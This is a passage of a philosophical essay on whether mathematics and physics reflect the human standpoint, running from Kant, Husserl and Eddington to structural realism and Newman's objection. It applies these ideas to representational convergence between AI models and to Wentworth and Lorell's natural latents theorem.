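Other philosophers kept part of Kant's view but gave up the claim that the a priori is permanent. Kant had held that a priori principles are both certain for all time and needed before a theory can describe any object at all. In 1920, Hans Reichenbach separated these two claims, rejecting the first and keeping the second.

His principles concern coordination, which means deciding what a mathematical term refers to in the world. Padovani notes that scholars usually trace this idea to Schlick, who later rejected the synthetic a priori altogether.

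A thought experiment by Henri Poincaré shows why coordination matters. In it, creatures live on a disc of radius $R$ that is hot at the centre and cold at the edge. The length of everything on the disc, including the creatures and their measuring rods, is proportional to $R^2 - r^2$, where $r$ is the distance from the centre. A rod that is one metre long at the centre is 75 centimetres long halfway out and 19 centimetres long nine-tenths of the way out. The creatures need ever more rod lengths to approach the edge and never reach it, so they conclude that their world is infinite and its geometry non-Euclidean. An outsider sees a finite, flat disc on which rods shrink. Both descriptions fit every measurement, so nobody can measure the geometry without first deciding which objects keep their length.

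The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical positivism* describes another compromise, proposed by Rudolf Carnap. He held that only the topology of space, meaning how its regions connect, is a priori, and that distances and angles depend on how physical bodies behave. The logical empiricists abandoned both compromises and adopted Schlick's view.

The philosopher Michael Friedman later revived Reichenbach's approach. Without the calculus and the laws of motion, "acceleration" would have had no exact meaning, and Newton could not have stated his law of gravity. Friedman therefore considered both to be a priori relative to Newton's theory, even though physicists later revised the laws of motion. He assigned a similar role in general relativity to the principle of equivalence, which connects gravity with acceleration. The paper on Schlick questions this example because massive spin-2 gravity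 has very different foundations from general relativity but should make nearly the same predictions. The principle may therefore not be necessary for describing what we observe.

The revised view fits the history of physics better than Kant's own but explains less. Kant could say that mathematics must fit experience because people can't perceive in any other way. If scientists can replace the framework when observations contradict it, the fit depends partly on the world. The framework then resembles a learner's inductive bias, such as the rule of constant steps that led SciNet to angles centred on the Sun.

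### How measurement idealises nature

Edmund Husserl traced the mathematical picture of nature to a historical practice rather than to a fixed form of the mind. His unfinished book *The Crisis of European Sciences* (1936) starts with the world of everyday life, where shapes are only roughly straight or round. A carpenter can make a board flatter, and a better tool can make it flatter still. People arrive at the idea of a perfect plane, which nobody has ever perceived, by imagining that this improvement never ends. Geometry is the science of such ideal shapes.

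Galileo Galilei inherited geometry as a finished science. According to Husserl, he did not ask how people had arrived at its ideal shapes, and he treated nature as if it consisted of them. Warmth, colour and sound don't have shapes, so physicists measured them indirectly, using something whose length varies with the quality, such as the liquid in a thermometer. Husserl thinks people go wrong when they then take the numbers for what nature really is and the felt warmth for a mere effect on the mind. He compares the formulas to clothing that people mistake for the body underneath.

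Galileo's experiments with balls on sloping boards illustrate what Husserl had in mind. Under Galileo's law, a ball rolling from rest covers distances in the ratio 1:3:5:7 in successive equal intervals of time. No real ball does this exactly, because the board is rough and the air resists. The law describes an ideal ball on an ideal slope, and Galileo treated real balls' deviations from it as disturbances.

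Kant held that the space people perceive already has an exact geometry, whereas Husserl held that perception is vague and that people create exactness by measuring and idealising. On Husserl's account, a society without surveyors or craftsmen might have normal human perception but no concept of a perfect plane.

This explains where exact concepts come from better than it explains why they work. Real balls follow the law more closely as the board becomes smoother, which there would be no reason to expect if idealisation were only a human habit. In 1971, the astronaut David Scott dropped a hammer and a feather on the Moon, where there is almost no air, and they landed together, as Galileo's idealisation predicts, although Galileo had no way of taking measurements there.

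### The fisherman's net

The astronomer Arthur Eddington compared physics to fishing in *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939). A scientist studies sea life using a net with a two-inch mesh. After many catches, he concludes that no sea creature is shorter than two inches and that all sea creatures have gills. An onlooker objects that smaller fish may escape. The scientist replies that whatever his net can't catch is outside his subject. The net stands for the senses and intellectual tools that people use to study nature.

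Someone who had examined the net could have predicted the minimum length of the fish without catching any. Eddington thought that physicists could likewise derive the fundamental laws of physics by studying their own methods of observation.

The analogy works well for some discoveries. Most of the first planets astronomers found around Sun-like stars were giants in very small orbits. Such planets are uncommon, but they make a star wobble the most, and the instruments could detect that wobble.

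Eddington's net analogy works less well for the laws of physics. The mesh doesn't determine whether the fish have gills, how many fish there are or whether the net comes up empty. When Eddington tried to calculate the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism, from pure reasoning, he first got 1/136, then changed his argument to give 1/137 as measurements improved. The measured value is close to 1/137.036. His method didn't determine even this one number, so the way we observe nature probably explains much less of physics than he hoped.

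The analogy also doesn't fit Kant's view very well. The fisherman can buy a finer net and find out what he has been missing, as astronomers did when they started looking for stars dimmed by passing planets. If Kant is right, people can only perceive things in space and time, so they can never find out what another way of perceiving would show them.

### Why mathematics predicts what nobody has seen

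The physicist Eugene Wigner thought that the success of mathematics in physics was close to a miracle. In a 1960 essay, he pointed out that Newton could check his law of gravity only to about 4 per cent, yet it proved accurate to better than one part in a million. He also cited quantum mechanics, whose early rules came from simple problems such as the hydrogen atom. Physicists then applied the mathematics to helium, where the original rules made no sense, and the lowest energy they calculated agreed with experiment to one part in ten million.

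Mathematicians have also developed tools long before physicists needed them. Asvin G cites curved geometry, which Bernhard Riemann developed about sixty years before Albert Einstein used it, and complex numbers, which Gerolamo Cardano introduced to solve equations centuries before physicists used them in quantum mechanics.

Realists, who believe that successful theories describe a world independent of us, regard novel predictions as their best evidence. Newton's theory led astronomers to Neptune in 1846, within about a degree of the position Urbain Le Verrier had calculated. Paul Dirac's equation for the electron had unwanted solutions with negative energy, and he concluded that they described an unknown particle. Carl Anderson found this particle, the positron, in 1932. Neither Neptune nor the positron influenced how human perception developed, so it would be surprising if perception alone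 had made the predictions come true.

A follower of Kant can reply that Anderson identified the positron from a curved track in a photograph, which people perceive in space and time like everything else. Kant accepted that science could discover things too subtle for the senses, as long as laws connected them with something people can perceive. On this view, the predictions concern possible human experience, however remote.

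The reply is consistent, but it doesn't explain why some predictions fail. Le Verrier used the same method to predict a planet, which he called Vulcan, from a small irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers never found it, and general relativity later explained the irregularity without it. Both predictions fitted the form of human perception and Newton's laws, but only Neptune existed, so something other than the perceiver must determine which predictions succeed. Kant could agree, since he thought that the content of experience comes from outside the mind, but he would deny that this reveals what things are like in themselves.

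Asvin G answers Wigner by arguing that physicists and mathematicians both choose what to study. They favour subjects in which a short description covers many facts, as James Clerk Maxwell's four equations cover magnets, static electricity and light. Mathematical concepts that prove useful in many areas survive and become well developed, so they are ready when physicists need them. Much of biology can't be described nearly as briefly, and fewer people call the usefulness of mathematics there miraculous.

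Selection can explain part of the success, but only if there are patterns with short descriptions to select. Such patterns are rare. Of all sequences of a thousand binary digits, fewer than one in 500 has a description at least ten digits shorter, so a world of random events would offer physicists almost nothing to choose. Selection also can't explain the discovery of Neptune, because astronomers chose where to look before they knew whether the theory would hold there. Asvin G accepts that the shortness of nature's rules remains unexplained.

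### Whether aliens would share human physics

If people supply part of the form of physics, other intelligent species might supply a different form. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in the 1980s that they probably would. The laws of nature may be the same everywhere, but a science also depends on its practitioners' senses, needs and interests. A species in a dark, turbulent ocean, for example, might know a great deal about currents and pressure but have no astronomy and little use for the idea of a solid body moving in a straight line.

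Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, took the opposite view. He argued that all intelligent beings have limited time, energy and materials, so they should arrive at many of the same economical ideas. He supported this with an experiment in which he and Daniel Bobrow ran thousands of the simplest Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols by fixed rules. Most soon stopped or repeated themselves. Nearly all of the few that did anything more interesting did a kind of counting. Minsky concluded that any mind searching through simple processes would come across arithmetic.

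The experiment is better evidence about number than about physics. Counting appears without human senses or language, although people invented the type of machine and decided what looked like counting. But no such search produces the concept of force, and human physicists don't need that concept when they use energies instead.

The particle physicist Daniel Whiteson returned to the question in *Do Aliens Speak Physics?* (2025), a book with the artist Andy Warner that Physics World's *Talking physics with an alien civilization* introduces. In *Aliens might not have the same physics as us*, he separates two claims that physicists often combine. The first, Newton's claim that the same laws apply on Earth and in the heavens, has strong evidence. For example, the second law of thermodynamics, which engineers and scientists worked out with steam engines, also holds when black holes merge more than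 a billion light-years away. The second claim, which the astronomer Carl Sagan believed, is that every intelligent species must discover these laws. Whiteson points out that this extrapolates from a single example, human science.

He is right that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Gravity acts on a species whether or not it formulates a law of gravity. But Rescher's and Minsky's views are less opposed than they seem. Economy may lead different species to similar ideas about the same problem, while their bodies and surroundings determine which problems they work on.

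### The human standpoint in training data

AI systems offer a second example that is only partly independent of humans, because people have already selected much of the data these systems receive. An ordinary camera records roughly the band of light that human eyes can see, at a rate that looks smooth to human viewers. Theory also influences what instruments record. At the Large Hadron Collider, bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second, and filters at the ATLAS experiment keep data from only a few thousand of those crossings. Physicists use their theories to decide which events the filters should keep.

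The most important human contribution for Kant's question is the format of the data, which already included space and time. The orbit-predicting transformer received each planet's coordinates in chronological order, and SciNet received angles at regular intervals. Husserl would say that people had already idealised the world before the networks began to learn. These networks therefore couldn't show whether a learner without human perception would need space and time.

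Neither agreement nor disagreement between machines and people can therefore refute Kant, because he allowed that other finite beings might or might not share the human standpoint. Where they agree, the machines may also have acquired that standpoint from their training data. Comparing learners can't show what things are like apart from every way of perceiving them.

A comparison can test the more limited claim that a learner must have the idea of space before it can learn from experience. In 2003, David Philipona and colleagues simulated an organism that didn't know what its sensors detected or what its motor commands did. By analysing how the sensor readings depended on the commands and the surroundings, their procedure could work out how many independent ways a rigid body can move in the organism's space. In ordinary space there are six: three directions and three rotations. The result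 suggests that a learner can discover at least this feature of space without being given coordinates. But people had programmed that space into the simulated world, and people recognised the number six as a fact about space. With a robot that had unlabelled sensors in the real world, nobody would need to program the space, but people would still have to recognise what the number meant.

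## What agreement between learners can prove about the world

Comparing learners might show how things in the world are related, even if, as Kant's view implies, it can't show what the world is like apart from all perception. Structural realism is the view that science can discover the relations in nature even when it is wrong about the objects themselves. If that is right, two learners could believe in different objects and still discover the same relations.

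### Relations that outlast their objects

Bertrand Russell defended an early version of this view in 1927. He thought that people know physical things only through their effects on the senses, and that the pattern of these effects reveals the pattern of their causes but nothing else about them. Two collections have the same structure, in his sense, if someone could pair their members so that a relation holds in one exactly when a corresponding relation holds in the other. For example, a printed melody shares a structure with its performance because higher notes on the page correspond to higher pitches, even though ink doesn't resemble sound.

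In 1989, John Worrall used structural realism to explain how science can make progress while scientists keep abandoning the things they once believed in. In the 1820s, Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a surface reflects, assuming that light was a vibration in an elastic substance called the ether. For light that hits glass head-on, the reflected share is

$$R = \left(\frac{n_1-n_2}{n_1+n_2}\right)^2$$

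where $n_1$ and $n_2$ measure how much air and glass slow the light down. With values of 1 and 1.5, the glass reflects 4 per cent. Physicists later gave up the ether, but the same formula follows from James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetic fields.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* counts Arthur Eddington among the pioneers of structural realist views. It also describes James Ladyman's distinction between the epistemic form, which holds that structure is all people can know about the world, and the ontic form, which holds that structure is all there is.

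### Newman's objection

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that Russell's claim says almost nothing if the relation can be any relation at all. Suppose a theory claims only that there are three objects and some relation that puts them in order:

$$D = \{1,2,3\}, \qquad R = \{(1,2),\,(1,3),\,(2,3)\}$$

We can pair a hammer with 1, the Moon with 2 and an orange with 3, and define a relation $S$ as the set of pairs (hammer, Moon), (hammer, orange) and (Moon, orange). The three objects then have exactly the structure the theory describes, and we know this without examining them. Of the six ways to pair the objects with the numbers, one orders them by weight. The theory is equally true under that pairing and under the one used here, which gives nothing of interest.

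The same method works for any structure $(D,R)$ and any collection $A$ of the same size. Choose a one-to-one pairing $f: A \to D$ and define

$$S = \{(x,y) \in A \times A : (f(x),f(y)) \in R\}$$

Then $A$ with the relation $S$ has the same structure as $D$ with the relation $R$. So to say that some relation in the world has a given structure is only to say that the world contains enough objects.

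Philosophers often state the objection using Frank Ramsey's method of replacing each technical term in a theory with a phrase such as "there is some property that". The rewritten theory still makes all the original predictions about what people can observe, and beyond those it states only how many objects there are. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) makes this point to correct the common misreading that the rewritten theory states only the number of objects.

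Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman, saying he had never really meant that people know only structure, because he had assumed that physical things are connected in space and time with what people perceive. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, instead defends Russell's original view. He argues that Newman never showed structural claims to be uninformative, and that they may be the most anyone can hope for. This defence preserves structural realism, but it gives little help in deciding whether a machine has found mass or another quantity with the same structure.

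### What the objection means for alignment scores

Before computing an alignment score, researchers fix the relation, which is the distance between vectors, and the pairing, which matches each image with its own caption. Newman's objection doesn't make these scores trivial, because his method works only if someone can choose the relation afterwards.

If the relation is fixed, a match on more than three items is unlikely to happen by chance, even if the pairing is left open. Three items have three distances, and one of the six possible pairings will always make two models rank those distances in the same order. But four items have six distances, which can be ranked in 720 orders, and there are only 24 pairings. If the orders were random, some pairing would give a perfect match only one time in 30. With ten items, the chance is practically zero.

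Researchers have used this fact to match images with words without being told which belong together. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes an experiment in which Schnaus and colleagues compared only the distances within an image model with those within a language model. Their classifier correctly named 51 per cent of the pictures in a standard set of small photographs, while guessing would get 10 per cent. The two models must therefore have shared real structure.

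The objection applies again when someone concludes that the models share the structure of reality. Reality doesn't come with a list of distances, so nobody can compute a score between a model and the world itself. Some relation in the world trivially matches the models' distances, so an informative claim has to name the relation. For example, the Moon and Mars are close in shape, less close in mass, and far apart in how often people photograph them.

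Huh and colleagues do name a relation in their mathematical argument, which is how often events occur together. This protects the Platonic Representation Hypothesis from Newman's objection, but it also narrows the hypothesis, because learners can agree about which events occur together without agreeing about mass or force.

Probes can also come close to Newman's method, since a flexible enough probe can fit even scrambled labels. Testing the probe on new items rules this out, because the probe then has to use a relation fixed before the test.

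### What connects a structure to the world

The most direct reply to Newman is to allow only real physical relations, such as "is heavier than" or "attracts", and exclude invented ones. But anyone who can tell which relations are real already knows more than structure. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi tried to avoid restricting the relations by adding phrases such as "it is physically necessary that" to the theory. The invented relation would then fail, because no law of nature connects the hammer, the Moon and the orange in the order above. Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, replies that their solution works only if they also restrict which relations count.

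Another reply looks at what a system does with its internal structure. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, cites Newman's paper as an early warning that matching structures are easy to find. On this account, a match counts as a representation only if the system's processing depends on the internal relations and its success depends on how well they match the outside ones. Rats have brain cells that are each active in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. If a rat uses these relations to plan a short route, it will get lost when they don't match the layout of the maze. The same relations might by chance match the layout of some distant asteroids, but that match wouldn't help the rat find its way, so it wouldn't count as a representation.

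Language models are a harder case because text has its own structure, which resembles the world's. Chen, Gan and colleagues pushed two models' internal activity away from the true coordinates of a city, and the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Williams accepts that this is the right kind of experiment but notes that it didn't test the rival explanation, that the models rely on which words occur together. The real pattern of capitals and the pattern in text differ for Australia if people mention it more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra. Researchers could shift a model's activity towards each pattern and see which shift improves its answers more.

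What counts as an improvement depends on how the model was trained. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people had heard. A model trained only to predict text would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", because most people would write that. Williams argues that a model also trained on human ratings of its answers has to be right as well, so "Warsaw" would be a mistake for that model. But raters who hadn't heard about the move would reward "Warsaw" too, so their ratings reflect what they believe and only indirectly the facts. A robot can get more direct feedback on physical concepts, because if it underestimates the mass of a box, it will fail to lift the box whatever anyone believes.

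### Other explanations of the shared structure

Ramidi and Scharp think different models share a structure, but they reject the Platonic explanation for it. They separate five claims that they think Huh and colleagues conflate.

| Claim | Ramidi and Scharp's position |
|---|---|
| Models of different kinds share a structure | Accept |
| They share more of it over time | Leave open, but see considerable evidence |
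| The shared structure is accurate | Leave open |
| It is becoming more accurate | Leave open |
| It represents the fundamental structure of reality | Reject |

One argument against treating agreement between learners as proof about the world is that the structure they share includes things that don't exist. English and Portuguese models both place "dragon" near their words for "serpent" and "monster", and image models could do the same with pictures. Another is that some descriptions depend on the person or the scale of measurement. Lukewarm water feels hot to a cold hand and cold to a hot one, and a day at 10 °C is "twice as hot" as one at 5 °C only in Celsius.

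These arguments show that a shared concept need not refer to anything fundamental, but they don't show that no shared concept does. The temperature example suggests how physicists can improve a concept. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the warmer day is 1.8 per cent hotter, and this ratio doesn't depend on where people chose to put zero.

Ramidi and Scharp propose a causal explanation in place of the Platonic one. Things occur together in human experience, people write about them and photograph them together, and models learn the resulting patterns. This explains why models share concepts of dragons as well as dogs. *An Ontology of Representations* similarly argues that current models converge on the world at a human scale, filtered through human instruments and theories. Both accounts explain agreement between models trained on captioned photographs better than agreement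 between the small networks that learned modular addition, which converged on circular representations without any record of human experience.

Landau and Keren suggest a weaker reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge on a statistical model of whatever produces their data. This reading implies nothing about what reality is ultimately like. They object only to the stronger reading. They argue that to support it, researchers would have to identify the parts of a network that carry a given content and show how those parts contribute to success and failure at a task. They don't think machines are incapable of this kind of representation. Some philosophers tie representation to biological evolution, which would exclude machines, but Nicholas Shea allows learning to play the same role.

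### When one learner's concept must be available to another

A theorem from 2025 gives a case in which agreement about predictions does guarantee a shared concept. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable, a quantity that is not itself in the data. Alice's latent variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

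- **Mediation:** once $\Lambda$ is known, neither part gives any further information about the other, so $P(X_1,X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$.

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas. Imagine a box of helium divided by a thin metal wall, with $N$ atoms on each side and the same temperature throughout. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the velocities of the atoms in the left and right halves. Alice can estimate the temperature from the average energy of the atoms in either half, with a typical relative error of

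$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{3N}}$$

With $10^{20}$ atoms in each half and a temperature of 300 kelvin, the error is less than a ten-millionth of a degree, so redundancy holds almost perfectly. Mediation holds too. Before Alice knows the temperature, finding fast atoms on the left gives her reason to expect fast atoms on the right, but once she knows it, finding an unusually fast atom on the left doesn't help her predict speeds on the right.

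Bob has never heard of temperature. He explains the connection between the halves by the atoms' average speed $\bar{v}$, which is 1,260 metres per second. Alice's temperature is a function of his variable:

$$T = \frac{\pi m \bar{v}^2}{8k}$$

where $m$ is the mass of a helium atom and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. This gives 300 kelvin, and a speed of 1,455 metres per second would give 400.

The theorem implies that something like this must happen whichever latent variable Bob uses, provided that it also satisfies mediation and that he and Alice make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$. When Bob's variable is fixed at one value, the two halves are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent as well. But they are also always equal, since both give Alice's temperature. Independent quantities that are always equal cannot vary, so each value of Bob's variable corresponds to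 a single temperature.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent has this guarantee. Bob could use the complete list of velocities in the left half as his latent variable, because someone who knows that list learns nothing more about the right half by looking at the left. He could also use the list for the right half instead. Alice's variable has to be a function of Bob's in both cases, so she must be able to compute it from either half. If she added the velocity of one atom on the left, Bob could no longer compute her variable from the list for the right half.

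The guarantee holds in only one direction. Alice can't recover Bob's list of velocities from the temperature. But if Bob's variable is also a natural latent, Alice and Bob can each compute the other's variable from their own, and the two variables differ only in how they label the same information.

The result still applies when its conditions are slightly violated. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two answers usually agree, but not always, so redundancy holds only approximately. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has, on average, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the answer, compared with one bit for the toss of a fair coin.

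### What the theorem assumes

The most demanding assumption is that Alice and Bob give the same probability to every possible observation of the two parts. Equal accuracy is not enough, because two learners can be right equally often but make different mistakes. Few of the systems researchers have compared come close to meeting this condition. For example, V-JEPA and people had similar error rates when judging single clips of impossible events, but that doesn't show they expected the same things.

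Alice and Bob must also divide their observations into the same parts, and each must have a latent variable that explains the whole connection between those parts. A network that memorises cases may have no such variable. A natural latent may not even exist, since many pairs of observations have no summary that can be worked out from either part alone and that accounts for everything the two parts share.

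Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that Bob has the information, not that he uses it or could easily extract it. It also gives no reason to prefer one of two descriptions that contain the same information. For example, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be exact observations of a light planet's path around a star in two successive years. Kepler could summarise the path by five numbers: the length of the ellipse, how elongated it is, which way it points, when the planet is closest to the star and how long an orbit takes. Newton could use five others: two for the planet's position at an agreed moment, two for its velocity and one for the strength of the star's pull. Either year's observations determine all ten numbers, and either set of five determines the path in both years, so both sets are natural latents.

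### Natural or merely convergent

The theorem is part of a research programme based on John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. The critical essay *Abstractions are not Natural* describes the hypothesis as the claim that some short summaries of the world are so useful for prediction that a wide variety of minds should arrive at them.

A 2026 essay, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, proposes a weaker claim based on convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both need to swim fast, although their ancestors were very different. But both also inherited a backbone. Squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look nothing like them. Learners may likewise reach the same concept because they face similar problems with similar equipment, and a change in the equipment could lead them elsewhere. The essay expects learners to share more concepts as they have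 more in common:

| What the learners share | Concepts they should share |
|---|---|
| The laws of physics | Arithmetic, geometry, lasting objects, cause and effect |
| Also a similar size and way of life | Solids, liquids, containers, paths, tools |
| Also human data | Apples, chairs, money, promises |

Sensors matter as well, so a learner that relies on sonar should form some concepts that a learner with cameras does not.

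The essay supports this with Fort and colleagues' study of image classifiers. Ordinary classifiers agree with people about normal photographs, but a change that people barely notice can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to give consistent answers for the same picture at several resolutions. To make these classifiers mistake a cloud for a mountain, an attacker had to add a dark outline and turn the white of the cloud into snow, so the picture began to look like a mountain to people too. Both kinds of classifier saw pictures of the same world, but the closer match with human vision depended on how they processed those pictures.

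One reader replies that nearly every learner needs to predict well and save time and memory, so learners with different senses should still share many concepts. Minsky made a similar argument about aliens. This is plausible for lasting objects, since describing an apple atom by atom takes about $10^{25}$ numbers, while describing its position and motion takes only a few.

The gas example suggests that the two hypotheses are closer than they look. If each half of the box held only two atoms, the typical error in the temperature would be 58 per cent, and the halves would often give very different answers. Temperature is a natural latent only for observers who deal with large numbers of atoms at once. The atoms behave the same way for everyone, but whether a summary of them is natural depends on how an observer divides up the world, which depends partly on the observer's size and senses. A useful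 experiment would give learners the same simulated gas at different scales and check at which scale they begin to use temperature.

### Theories that fit equally well

A choice between theories is underdetermined if the evidence doesn't settle it, though sometimes more evidence would. Ramidi and Scharp argue against the Platonic hypothesis using "grue", a word Nelson Goodman invented. A thing is grue if it is green and observed before a certain date, such as 2050, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald anyone has seen is both green and grue, yet people expect emeralds first observed after that date to be green. Defining "grue" in terms of "green" and "blue" takes a date, which makes it seem the more complicated word, but a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

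Someone could construct a similar law of gravity that is inverse-square until 2050 and inverse-cube afterwards. It would fit all observations to date as well as Newton's law does. If a thousand networks all learned the inverse-square law, their agreement would show that they share a preference for unchanging laws. That preference may well be correct, and observing the planets in 2051 could confirm it in a way that counting networks can't.

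In other cases, no observation could help. W. V. O. Quine argued that theories can agree on everything observable and still describe different things. In the 1920s, Élie Cartan showed how to rewrite Newton's theory of gravity without a gravitational force. In his version, a falling stone follows the straightest available path through curved spacetime, and it falls exactly as Newton predicted. The networks' two possible descriptions of a pendulum, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, are a similar case.

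A structural realist can answer that Newton and Cartan agree on what matters, since both relate the same masses to the same accelerations. This is a good answer if the aim is to know those relations, and it avoids Newman's objection because it specifies which relations they are. But it gives up the claim that force itself is part of nature. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that advanced AI systems will depart from human concepts more in theoretical physics than in everyday perception. The essay notes that people have replaced their basic physics several times since ancient Greece but have hardly changed their concept of a dog.

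Probes would not easily reveal such a departure. Anyone who knows a stone's mass and its path in Cartan's theory can calculate Newton's force, so a probe for force could succeed on a network that represented gravity only as curvature. An intervention that increased the force would change the predicted fall in the same way as one that increased the curvature. Researchers who knew only Newton's theory would conclude that the network had learned about force, and they could not discover their mistake from its predictions.
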